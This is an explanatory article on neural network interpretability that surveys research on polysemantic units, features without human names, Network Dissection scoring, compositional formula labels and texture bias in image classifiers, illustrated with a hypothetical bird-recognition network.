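# Neural network features that match no human concept: mixed neurons, unnamed features and the bird-recognition example

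## What a network's internal features are, and three ways they can fail to match a human concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the procedure that trains the network, but the detectors inside it form during training. In networks for image recognition, some of these detectors correspond to things people have words for, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's snout. Others match no familiar concept, and since about 2013 researchers have been trying to work out what they respond to and why they are so hard to name.

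In a network trained only to tell bird species apart, one detector might respond to a certain streaky texture, in a certain range of colours, along a certain curve, but not to a beak, a wing bar or anything else a birdwatcher would name. This detector is hypothetical, and no published experiment appears to have recorded it. Bird-recognition networks do exist, however. Duke Today (2019) reported that researchers at Duke University trained one on 11,788 photographs of 200 species without ever telling it which part of a picture was a beak.

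The streak detector responds to the same mixture of texture, colour and curve every time, and it might well help to separate two similar sparrows, but there is no name for what it detects. It can look a lot like a detector that responds to unrelated things, and telling the two apart takes some work.

### Layers, units and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A *unit*, or neuron, is one component of a layer, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. Researchers say that a unit fires when its activation is well above zero.

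Most layers of an image network apply the same detectors at every position in the picture. A unit in such a layer is usually a *channel*, which is one detector and its activations across the whole picture. For example, the third layer of the network used in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) outputs 384 numbers at each position, one for each channel.

Researchers can also treat a weighted combination of units as a single detector, for instance half of one unit's activation plus half of another's. They call such a combination a *direction* because its weights define a direction in a space where each unit in the layer is an axis. This space has hundreds of axes, and the layer's activations for one picture are a point in it. A single unit is a direction along one axis.

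*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that whether a layer's axes are more meaningful than its other directions depends on the layer. If the layer's output goes straight into further weighted sums, one could rotate all the axes and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the network's behavior, so the original axes have no special meaning. A function like the ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. This makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

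Training adjusts the network's weights in repeated steps. Each step runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also called GoogLeNet, and found units that respond to curves at particular angles. This surprised them because the training task was to sort photographs into categories far removed from curves, with "no explicit incentive for the network to form meaningful neurons". A detector lasts through training if it helps to lower the error, whether or not people have a word for what it detects.

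### Three kinds of mismatch

A *feature* here means a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it. A *human concept* is a category that people share and can name, such as "beak" or "striped". A unit can fail to match a human concept in three ways. It may mix several unrelated features, in which case researchers call it *polysemantic*, as opposed to a *monosemantic* unit, which responds to only one thing. The network may have spread one feature over many units, so that no single unit tracks it. Or the unit may quite consistently track a single feature that people have no name for.

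The activations below are invented. Units A to E belong to one layer of the imaginary bird network, and the second-to-last column shows a direction, calculated as (B + C − D) / 2.

| Picture | A | B | C | D | (B + C − D) / 2 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wire fence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red throat | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Webbed foot | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
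| White eye-ring | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown streaks on a curved flank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dry brown reeds, bent to the same curve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The same flank, tinted grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A is a mixed unit because it fires for both hooked beaks and wire fences. The red throat is a spread feature. Units B and C both fire for it, but B also fires for webbed feet and C for eye-rings, while the direction gives 4 for a red throat and 0 for everything else. B, C and D each look polysemantic here, even though there are only three features for the three units. So mixed units can arise without a shortage of units. Superposition, the best-known explanation for them, assumes such a shortage. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the observation that a unit fires for several things from superposition, which is one hypothesis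 about the cause.

Unit E, the streak detector, fires for both a sparrow and a clump of reeds, so someone who glanced at the pictures that activate it most strongly might group it with unit A. But unit E needs texture, curve and colour together, while unit A needs only one of the two things it responds to. The grey flank has the texture and curve but not the colour, and unit E's activation drops to zero.

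That test is a useful one, but it can mislead. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the case of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do it uses the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

with some units handling the sum and others the difference. A researcher who changes x and y one at a time will find a unit that fires when either of them is large, and will probably call it mixed. The unit is tracking one quantity, x + y.

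A reader's comment under the same essay extends the point to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. It imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that rises when a system warms up and sometimes when two gases mix. The researcher concludes that it "must be polysemantic," though the direction tracks a single quantity that physicists have named. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, another essay, makes a similar argument about ordinary words. The English word "gate" might seem to mix two meanings to people whose language has separate words for a gate for walkers and a gate for vehicles.

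So the meaning of "polysemantic" depends partly on the observer's vocabulary. If birdwatchers coined a word for unit E's streaks, the unit would become easy to label without any change to the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition to the definition. They count a unit as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each make it fire strongly and if interfering with those activations changes the network's behaviour related to both concepts. This excludes units that fire for both concepts without affecting the related behaviour, but someone still has to decide that the two concepts are distinct.

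### Four ways to find out what a unit responds to

The quickest way to investigate what a unit responds to is to run a large set of pictures through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. These *strongest example images* are real photographs and easy to read, but *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, points out that the usual top nine may all show just one of several things the unit responds to, and that it is often unclear which part of a picture matters. Cammarata and colleagues met the second problem with unit 3b:379, named for its layer and number. Many of the pictures that activate it most are of clocks, but it responds to the curve in them, so calling it a clock detector would be wrong.

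The pictures that activate a unit most strongly can also be unrepresentative of what it responds to. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic method for labelling units, checked its labels for some of the most interpretable units in two image networks. The labels mostly fit the top 0.1% of pictures, but pictures in the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things, only loosely related to the label. This is partly because the test set had few pictures of each thing.

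The remedy is to sample pictures across the full range of activations. Cammarata did this by hand for 3b:379, sorting more than 800 pictures into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one had activated the unit. The pictures that activated it strongly were curves. But the unit fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so strong activations are rare. To allow for this, the team weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. Curves and imperfect curves then made up 55% of the unit's total output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy pictures, and showed that many of the images labelled unrelated contained faint curves the labeller had missed. This explanation is reasonable, although 45% is a large share to attribute to error and noise.

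A single label may describe other units less well. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the pictures that cause weaker activations are often very different. They propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts instead. This helps with mixed units, but less with unnamed features. Like sorting by hand, it requires someone to choose the categories in advance, and "streaky, brownish and curved just so" is unlikely to be among them.

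*Feature visualization* avoids the need for categories, since it computes a picture from scratch. It starts from random noise, works out how a change in the colour of each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \Phi_{l,j}(x) - R(x) \right)$$

where Φ is the activation of unit j in layer l for the picture x, and R is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural. Because the method builds the picture out of whatever raises the activation, it does not fall for coincidences as example images do. Without the penalty, however, the result is usually unrecognisable, so the picture depends partly on the researcher's choice of R.

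Feature visualization can also blend different things that activate the same unit. A unit for bell peppers has to respond to both red and green ones, and a single computed picture tends to mix them. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the training pictures of peppers into ten clusters, averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the visualization from those averages instead of from noise. This produced ten pictures, some with red peppers and some with green or yellow ones. Even so, feature visualization shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so a weaker response to something else could go unnoticed.

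None of these methods shows whether the network uses the unit. To test that, researchers use *ablation*, which means switching the unit or direction off and seeing how the output changes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes how observing and manipulating units in this way can show which visual concepts matter for recognising each type of scene. If unit E detects streaks, and the bird network starts to confuse two sparrows once E is off, then the streaks matter for telling those sparrows apart. The confusion alone does not show that E detects streaks.

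A null result is harder to interpret because other parts of a network may make up for the missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect. Barez and colleagues also warn that a causal test can find one pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. The feature may also be spread across many units. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a study of a language model, found no task on which intervening on a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and effects appeared only across hundreds of neurons.

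Nguyen and colleagues found a unit that shows how much these methods can leave unexplained. The unit is in a late layer of 4,096 units, and feature visualization produced an image resembling a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 pictures that activated it most included divers, turtles, whales and sharks, which fit the label "something underwater", but pictures further down the ranking included bells, human faces and trucks. Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to the activation highlighted rounded outlines, a little like goggles, in many of the pictures.

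The team was left with three explanations. The unit might respond to a mix of different concepts, be one part of a code spread over many units, or detect "curved lines in the vague shape of goggles". These are the three mismatches from the table, and the team concluded that it was unclear what the unit detects. An obvious next test would have been to show the network drawings of goggle shapes without a diver or truck. Cammarata and colleagues later ran a similar test on curve detectors and found that simple drawn curves could push activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs.

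### What counts as a feature

Researchers disagree about what a feature is, partly because they use the word differently. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" sometimes refers to a part of the network and sometimes to a property of the input. Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes Olah and colleagues (2020) using "feature" for vehicles, which are "connected by weights", and for content, as in neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features". The meanings listed in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) all refer to vehicles, including neurons, directions and parts of circuits. Knowing whether a feature's content has a human name doesn't tell us whether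 its vehicle is one unit or many, or vice versa.

The rest of the disagreement is more than verbal. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions, and each treats unnamed features differently.

If a feature is any function of the input, we cannot distinguish a mixed unit from an unnamed feature. Unit E's streaks count as a feature under this definition, but so does "hooked beak or wire fence", which makes unit A a detector of a single feature. Elhage and colleagues object that cat and car seem to be features in a way that a blend of cat and car does not.

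If a feature is defined as a property that people can understand, the streaks may not count as one, and a researcher who fails to name unit E has found nothing. But AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover a chemical structure that matters for protein folding and that no chemist yet understands. It would be odd to say that the structure was not a feature until someone understood it.

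Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with the remaining definition in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own unit. Under this definition, a feature doesn't need a name. Beaks and fences also count as separate features even though unit A responds to both, since a larger network would presumably give each its own unit. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular and say they are not attached to it. It is also awkward to apply, because if a larger bird network had no unit for the streaks, one could always reply that the network was not large enough.

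*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a feature as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not it matches a human concept. Unit A does not represent one feature, because beaks and fences are easily separated. Unit E is a harder case. If streakiness, colour and curvature vary independently in bird photographs, the unit arguably combines three features, each with a name. If they mostly occur together on real birds, the combination has a better claim to be a single feature.

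Barez and colleagues use "feature" in two senses. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that "need not admit a natural human description", and a feature as a structure in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect. This definition includes unnamed features. But in the surrounding text they use "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, and they acknowledge that the other kind remains underexplored.

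*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that describing a feature does not show that it corresponds to a concept people use in their own reasoning, or that the description captures what the feature does in the computation. For example, someone could label unit E "brown streaks on a curved flank", which fits the sparrow well enough but not the reeds.

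## 2013 to 2020: the first attempts to give every unit a human name

Early attempts to describe a network's detectors mostly examined one unit at a time. A researcher found the pictures that activated a unit most and wrote down what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that individual units deserved this attention. To test this, they applied the same method to random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units.

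For a unit i, the usual procedure looks for the pictures x that give the highest value of

$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the picture, and e_i is a set of weights that picks out unit i and ignores the rest. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with random weights, so that every unit in the layer contributed a random amount. They tried this on a network trained to read handwritten digits. The top pictures for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They repeated the test with photographs on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and again the random directions looked as meaningful as the units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

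If random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units, there would be little point in naming the units. But the evidence for this was a few rows of pictures judged by eye. The digit test was also easy to pass, because nearly all the pictures for the lower-left loop were twos, and any row of twos will have something in common.

### Scoring a unit against a list of words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. Their method needs pictures in which someone has already marked where things are, so they merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, says Broden has 60,000 pictures. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each label corresponds to an English word. The labels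 cover hundreds of kinds of object and scene but only 47 textures and 11 colours.

The team ran every picture through the network and recorded each unit's activation at every position. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. A unit's activations form a coarse grid, so the team enlarged the grid to the size of the picture and marked the pixels above the threshold to show where the unit responds most strongly.

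They then compared the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept. The overlap score, known as *intersection over union* or IoU, is the number of pixels in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels marked for unit k in picture x, L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, and the sums run over the pictures. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest score.

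Unit A from the imaginary bird network, which fires for both hooked beaks and wire fences, shows how this works. Suppose the collection has one million pixels, so the threshold marks 5,000 of them. Half of these fall on beaks and half on fences. If beaks cover 8,000 pixels in total, the score for "beak" is

$$\frac{2{,}500}{5{,}000 + 8{,}000 - 2{,}500} = \frac{2{,}500}{10{,}500} \approx 0.24$$

If fences cover 20,000 pixels, the score for "fence" is 2,500 / 22,500, or about 0.11. Both scores are well above the cutoff, but the unit gets the label "beak" and the fences are left out of the results.

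The cutoff is also low. With the same areas, a little over 500 marked pixels on beaks would be enough for the label, even if the other nine tenths were elsewhere. About 40 would fall on beaks by chance, so the label is informative, but less so than "beak detector" suggests.

Large concepts have the opposite problem. If sky covered 200,000 pixels, a unit whose marked pixels were all sky would score only 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025 and get no label. The threshold therefore affects which labels a unit can get. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried looser thresholds and found that labels shifted towards colours, textures and large regions. A unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both labelled "brown". They preferred the tight threshold because it brings out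 what is specific to each unit. But "brown" was not wrong either, and a single label cannot record both the colour and the more specific concept.

A unit with a low score can still be a useful detector. In 2020, Bau's team used the method again in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, with a threshold of 1% and a second network instead of human labellers to mark the concepts. One unit scored only 0.09 for "airplane", but its peak activation separated photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

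### Which units got a label

Bau and colleagues used paid online raters to check the labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise kinds of places. People wrote a short phrase for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the phrase fitted. If it did, the unit counted as one that people could describe. Raters then judged the algorithm's labels for the same units, mixed in with the human phrases, without knowing which were which. The table shows the results for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which apply the same detectors at every position. Conv1 is the layer nearest the input.

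| Layer | Units | Units people could describe | Of these, colour or texture | Of these, object, part or scene | Human phrases accepted | Algorithm's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 26 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 137 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 158 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 151 | 91% | 71% |

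The few units missing from the middle columns responded to materials. Almost all the describable units in the first layer responded to colours or textures, while most of those in the last layer responded to objects, parts or scenes.

The algorithm labeled texture units especially poorly. For texture units in conv5, Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 96% of the human phrases but only 39% of the algorithm's labels. The raters evidently agreed on what these units had in common, but the 47 texture words often did not describe it.

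Many units got no label. MIT CSAIL's online list of results, *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, gives labels to 99 units in a version of the same network trained for longer, about half as many as the 194 that people could describe in conv5. Some of the rest just missed the 0.04 cutoff, including candidates for "blue", "sky" and "road" that scored 0.03. *Learned Features* reports that in VGG, a deeper network, 193 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched no concept and another 91 were labelled "dog". VGG had learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs with many dog breeds among its categories, so these 91 units probably respond to different things about dogs, but the concept list had few words for the differences.

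The number of labels varied a lot between networks. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the units in each network's last convolutional layer whose label was an object:

| Network | Training pictures | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
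| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on places produced a wider range of object detectors than training on objects. Bau and colleagues' explanation is that a scene consists of many objects, so detectors for stoves and sinks help a network recognise a kitchen. ResNet, a much deeper network, had large counts partly because its last layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of different concepts by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

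The training task also affects which concepts the units match. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that was trained to colour in grey photographs and so never had colour in its input. In a network trained to predict the sounds that go with video frames, only 48 of the 256 units received labels. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows that many of these labels were textures such as "studded" and "zigzagged".

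All these counts depend on the choice of measure. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs...*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of how selective the units are in AlexNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). The estimates differed, and Gale and colleagues argue that such differences had led researchers to different conclusions about when object detectors form and what they do. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks under one measure than for estimating how many of a network's units are object detectors.

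### What happened when the units were rotated

The score gave Bau and colleagues a way to test Szegedy's claim. They took the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 and applied a random rotation, which replaces every unit with a weighted combination of all of them while preserving the information in the layer. In a layer with just two units, one for lamps and one for dogs, a rotation of 45 degrees would give

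$$\frac{\text{lamp} + \text{dog}}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{lamp} - \text{dog}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first combination fires for both lamps and dogs, and neither one matches a single word as well as the original units did.

The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, though it should have matched about as many if random directions were as meaningful as units. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on places and another trained on objects, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both.

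Despite the drop, the rotated layer was about as useful for classification. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers on top of it, the network classified 51.7% of places correctly, compared with 51.9% when they retrained those layers without the rotation. So a network can classify about as well with units that mostly don't match human words as with units that do.

Something similar can happen during ordinary training. Bau and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, a technique that rescales each layer's activations to speed up training. This version was slightly more accurate than the standard one, at 50.5% against 50.0%, but significantly fewer of its units matched a concept. They suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

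Zhou and colleagues also found a likely reason why random directions had looked convincing in 2013. They searched a rotated layer for the best detector of heads. The pictures that activated it most strongly looked highly consistent, but over the whole collection it matched heads less well than the best single unit did. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at the top pictures, where this difference is easy to miss.

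The rotation test is strong evidence against the claim that units are no better than random directions, but it is weaker evidence about directions chosen carefully. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites several studies that found directions encoding single features, which suggests that Szegedy and colleagues were right to look beyond units, even though random directions were the wrong place to look. The test also counts only matches to words on the list, so a rotated direction that perfectly tracked an unnamed texture would count as a failure.

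The labelled units also affect the network's output. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau's team switched off the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts in a VGG network. These units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, and without them the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units off, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off the other 492 units instead reduced accuracy only to 77.7%.

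The team found that units important to many kinds of place matched the list best, while units important to one kind or none matched it less well. Unit E only helps to distinguish two sparrows, so it would probably match the list poorly and be hard to name.

### When the right word is not on the list

Network Dissection can only return labels from its list. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is missing from the list, and Zhou and colleagues gave "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. They also mentioned units that might detect something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Such a unit would overlap with only a small part of each chair and might score too low to count.

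Unit E, the streak detector, could be labeled a bird detector or get no label, and neither result would show that it detects streaks. Suppose 3,000 of its 5,000 marked pixels are on birds and the rest are on reeds, and that birds cover 60,000 pixels in the collection. The score for "bird" is 3,000 / 62,000, or 0.048, so the unit is labeled a bird detector. If only 2,000 of the marked pixels are on birds, the score is 0.032 and the unit gets no label.

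Bau and colleagues' examples include a unit in AlexNet's conv4 that people called "horizontal lines" and the algorithm labelled "crosswalk". People called another unit in the same layer "windows", and the algorithm labelled it "chequered". Rows of windows on a building form a chequered pattern, so either label for this second unit could be right. Testing it on photographs of single windows and of chessboards would help to separate the two descriptions. The unit might well respond to a mixture, such as a grid of dark rectangles of a certain size, in which case both labels are only approximations.

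Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, relates the problem to the "bad lot" argument from the philosophy of science. The best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. Räz says that having people look at the pictures does not fully solve this, since one region of a picture can fit several descriptions. Where people see an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A similar unit in InceptionV1 scored 0.144 for "airplane" on the *Network Dissection* project page, but Bau and colleagues noted that it fires for both jets and white ellipsoids.

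Retraining gives another hint that labels can miss what a unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on places. One unit went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and on the way its best label was "white" and then "crystalline". They found 117 units whose concept had changed, and compared each one's old and new concepts by eye:

| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units |
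|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Perhaps the first unit always responded to some white, ragged texture that dogs and waterfalls share. But retraining changes the weights, so what the unit responds to may have changed too. The labels alone are not enough to tell which happened.

### Combining words into formulas

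Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the labelled pictures and the overlap score but let a label be a formula that combines words from the list using AND, OR and NOT. A unit for water that isn't blue could get the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained to recognise places.

A vocabulary of 1,105 words gives more than a million two-word formulas, so trying every longer formula is impractical. Mu and Andreas used a shortcut called beam search, which scores each word on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other word, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length, which Mu and Andreas set at ten words for most of their analysis.

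The original method labeled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A three-word formula raised the score to 0.12, and a ten-word formula raised it to 0.17. The longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word.

Across all the units, the average score rose from 0.059 with one word to 0.099 with ten, an increase of 68%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because a larger set of possible labels gives more chances of a good fit. A score of 0.099 is still low. If the marked pixels and the formula's pixels covered equal areas, only about 18% of each area would overlap with the other. Mu and Andreas attributed the remaining mismatch to noisy activations, errors by the units, or concepts missing from the list.

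They also inspected a random sample of 128 units. They called 40 of these (31%) polysemantic because each responded to at least some unrelated concepts, like the well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The other 88 seemed to have learned something meaningful. Of those, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower, and ten detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue.

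The remaining 28 had formulas that look absurd as lists of words but make sense as pictures. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a detector of vertical rails, which the list had no label for. The paper's appendix goes through the network's units in order, so its examples are not hand-picked. Here are five of them:

| Unit | Best formula found with up to three words | Mu and Andreas's description |
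|---|---|---|
| 5 | slum OR toilet OR pantry | debris |
| 14 | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers | fences, horizontal lines |
| 27 | cockpit OR wave OR viaduct | dome-like things |
| 32 | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | red things |
| 18 | badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine | polysemantic: rocks, forests, other |

Unit 32 shows that a higher-scoring description can be a worse one. The best single word for the unit was "red", with a score of 0.045, but the search replaced "red" with three places that often contain red things, which together scored 0.058.

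The formulas for units 27 and 18 look equally random, but inspectors noticed domes in the pictures for unit 27 and found no common property in those for unit 18. Unit 18 may do several jobs, or it may respond to one consistent texture that has no name and that the inspectors missed. The 31% figure therefore includes both units that do several jobs and units whose single job is hard to recognise, and the method cannot separate them.

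Some testable predictions did follow from the formulas. One unit that contributed to the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, so Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor. The network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake, which suggests that it was specific to the one they had studied. Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the answer to "fire escape", as one might expect if the network relies on rails, but this worked less reliably.

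Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards most candidates at every step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents the first method guaranteed to find it, though the method still builds formulas from the same list of words. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate written descriptions of neurons, points out that Network Dissection and the formulas both need pictures with labelled regions and mainly suit convolutional networks. Researchers have since largely replaced both methods with ones that don't need such pictures, including CLIP-Dissect and language models that write a free-text description of each unit.

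## 2018 to 2025: why image networks combine texture, colour and shape differently from people

Network Dissection and its successors looked for units that match a word. But training keeps whatever lowers the error, and several weak cues added together can lower it more than any one alone.

Suppose the imaginary bird network has to separate two similar sparrows, species A and species B, using a brownish colour, a streaky texture and a curved outline. Each cue is present in 80% of birds of species A and 20% of birds of species B, and within each species the cues occur independently. If the network relies on any one cue, answering "A" when it is present and "B" otherwise, it is right 80% of the time.

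Now suppose it answers "A" when at least two of the three cues are present. For a bird of species A, the chance of a right answer is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The same calculation applies to species B, with the cues absent instead of present, so overall accuracy is 89.6%. The error falls from 20% to 10.4%, or by nearly half.

One unit can do all of this by adding 1 for each cue that is present, subtracting 1, and replacing a negative result with zero.

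| Cues present | Unit's activation | Share of species A | Share of species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 9.6% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 38.4% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 51.2% | 0.8% |

The unit fires for a brown, streaky bird with the wrong outline, and also for a grey, streaky bird with the right one. It tracks a single quantity, the number of cues present, but like the unit that tracked x + y, it could be mistaken for polysemantic because no word covers both birds.

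Unit E, the streak detector, is stricter and fires only when texture, curve and colour are all present, as a unit that subtracted 2 instead of 1 would. Used alone, it would be right only 75.2% of the time, which is worse than a single cue, because it misses almost half of species A. But when it fires, the bird is 64 times as likely to be species A as species B, so it could still be useful alongside other units.

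The gain from adding cues depends on how often they occur together and how reliable each one is. If the three always occurred together, their sum would do no better than any one of them. If one cue were present in 95% of species A and 5% of species B, the best rule would ignore the other two, because that cue shifts the odds by a factor of 19, while the other two together shift them by 4 × 4 = 16.

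The calculation also leaves open where in the network the adding happens. A network could give each cue its own named unit and add the cues up only in the last layer. The calculation therefore explains why combined cues are useful, but not why a particular unit in the middle of a network should hold the combination.

### A cat's outline with elephant skin

People combine cues too, but networks may weight them differently. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures whose shape and texture point to different answers. They also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. That result was hard to interpret because networks often do badly on any kind of picture they were not trained on.

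The main test used style transfer, an algorithm that computes a new picture with the layout of one image and the texture of another. The source images were 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. All four networks tested had classified every source image correctly. Combining the images gave 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures in 16 categories, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified the original cat as "tabby cat" (71.1%) and the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" (63.9%).

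Ten people took the same test. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right or wrong answer. The 97 participants often cited for this work were spread over nine experiments.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
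| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran their own ResNet-50 on the pictures and found that its answer matched the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time. Shape therefore accounts for 19.5% of the answers that matched either cue (11.7 / 60.1), but about 40% of all answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the pictures seemed hard for people to recognise too.

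When the team told another group of ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, a substantial share of their answers still matched the shape. The networks' texture bias depended more on how the pictures were made, and was less pronounced in a control experiment where the team filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer.

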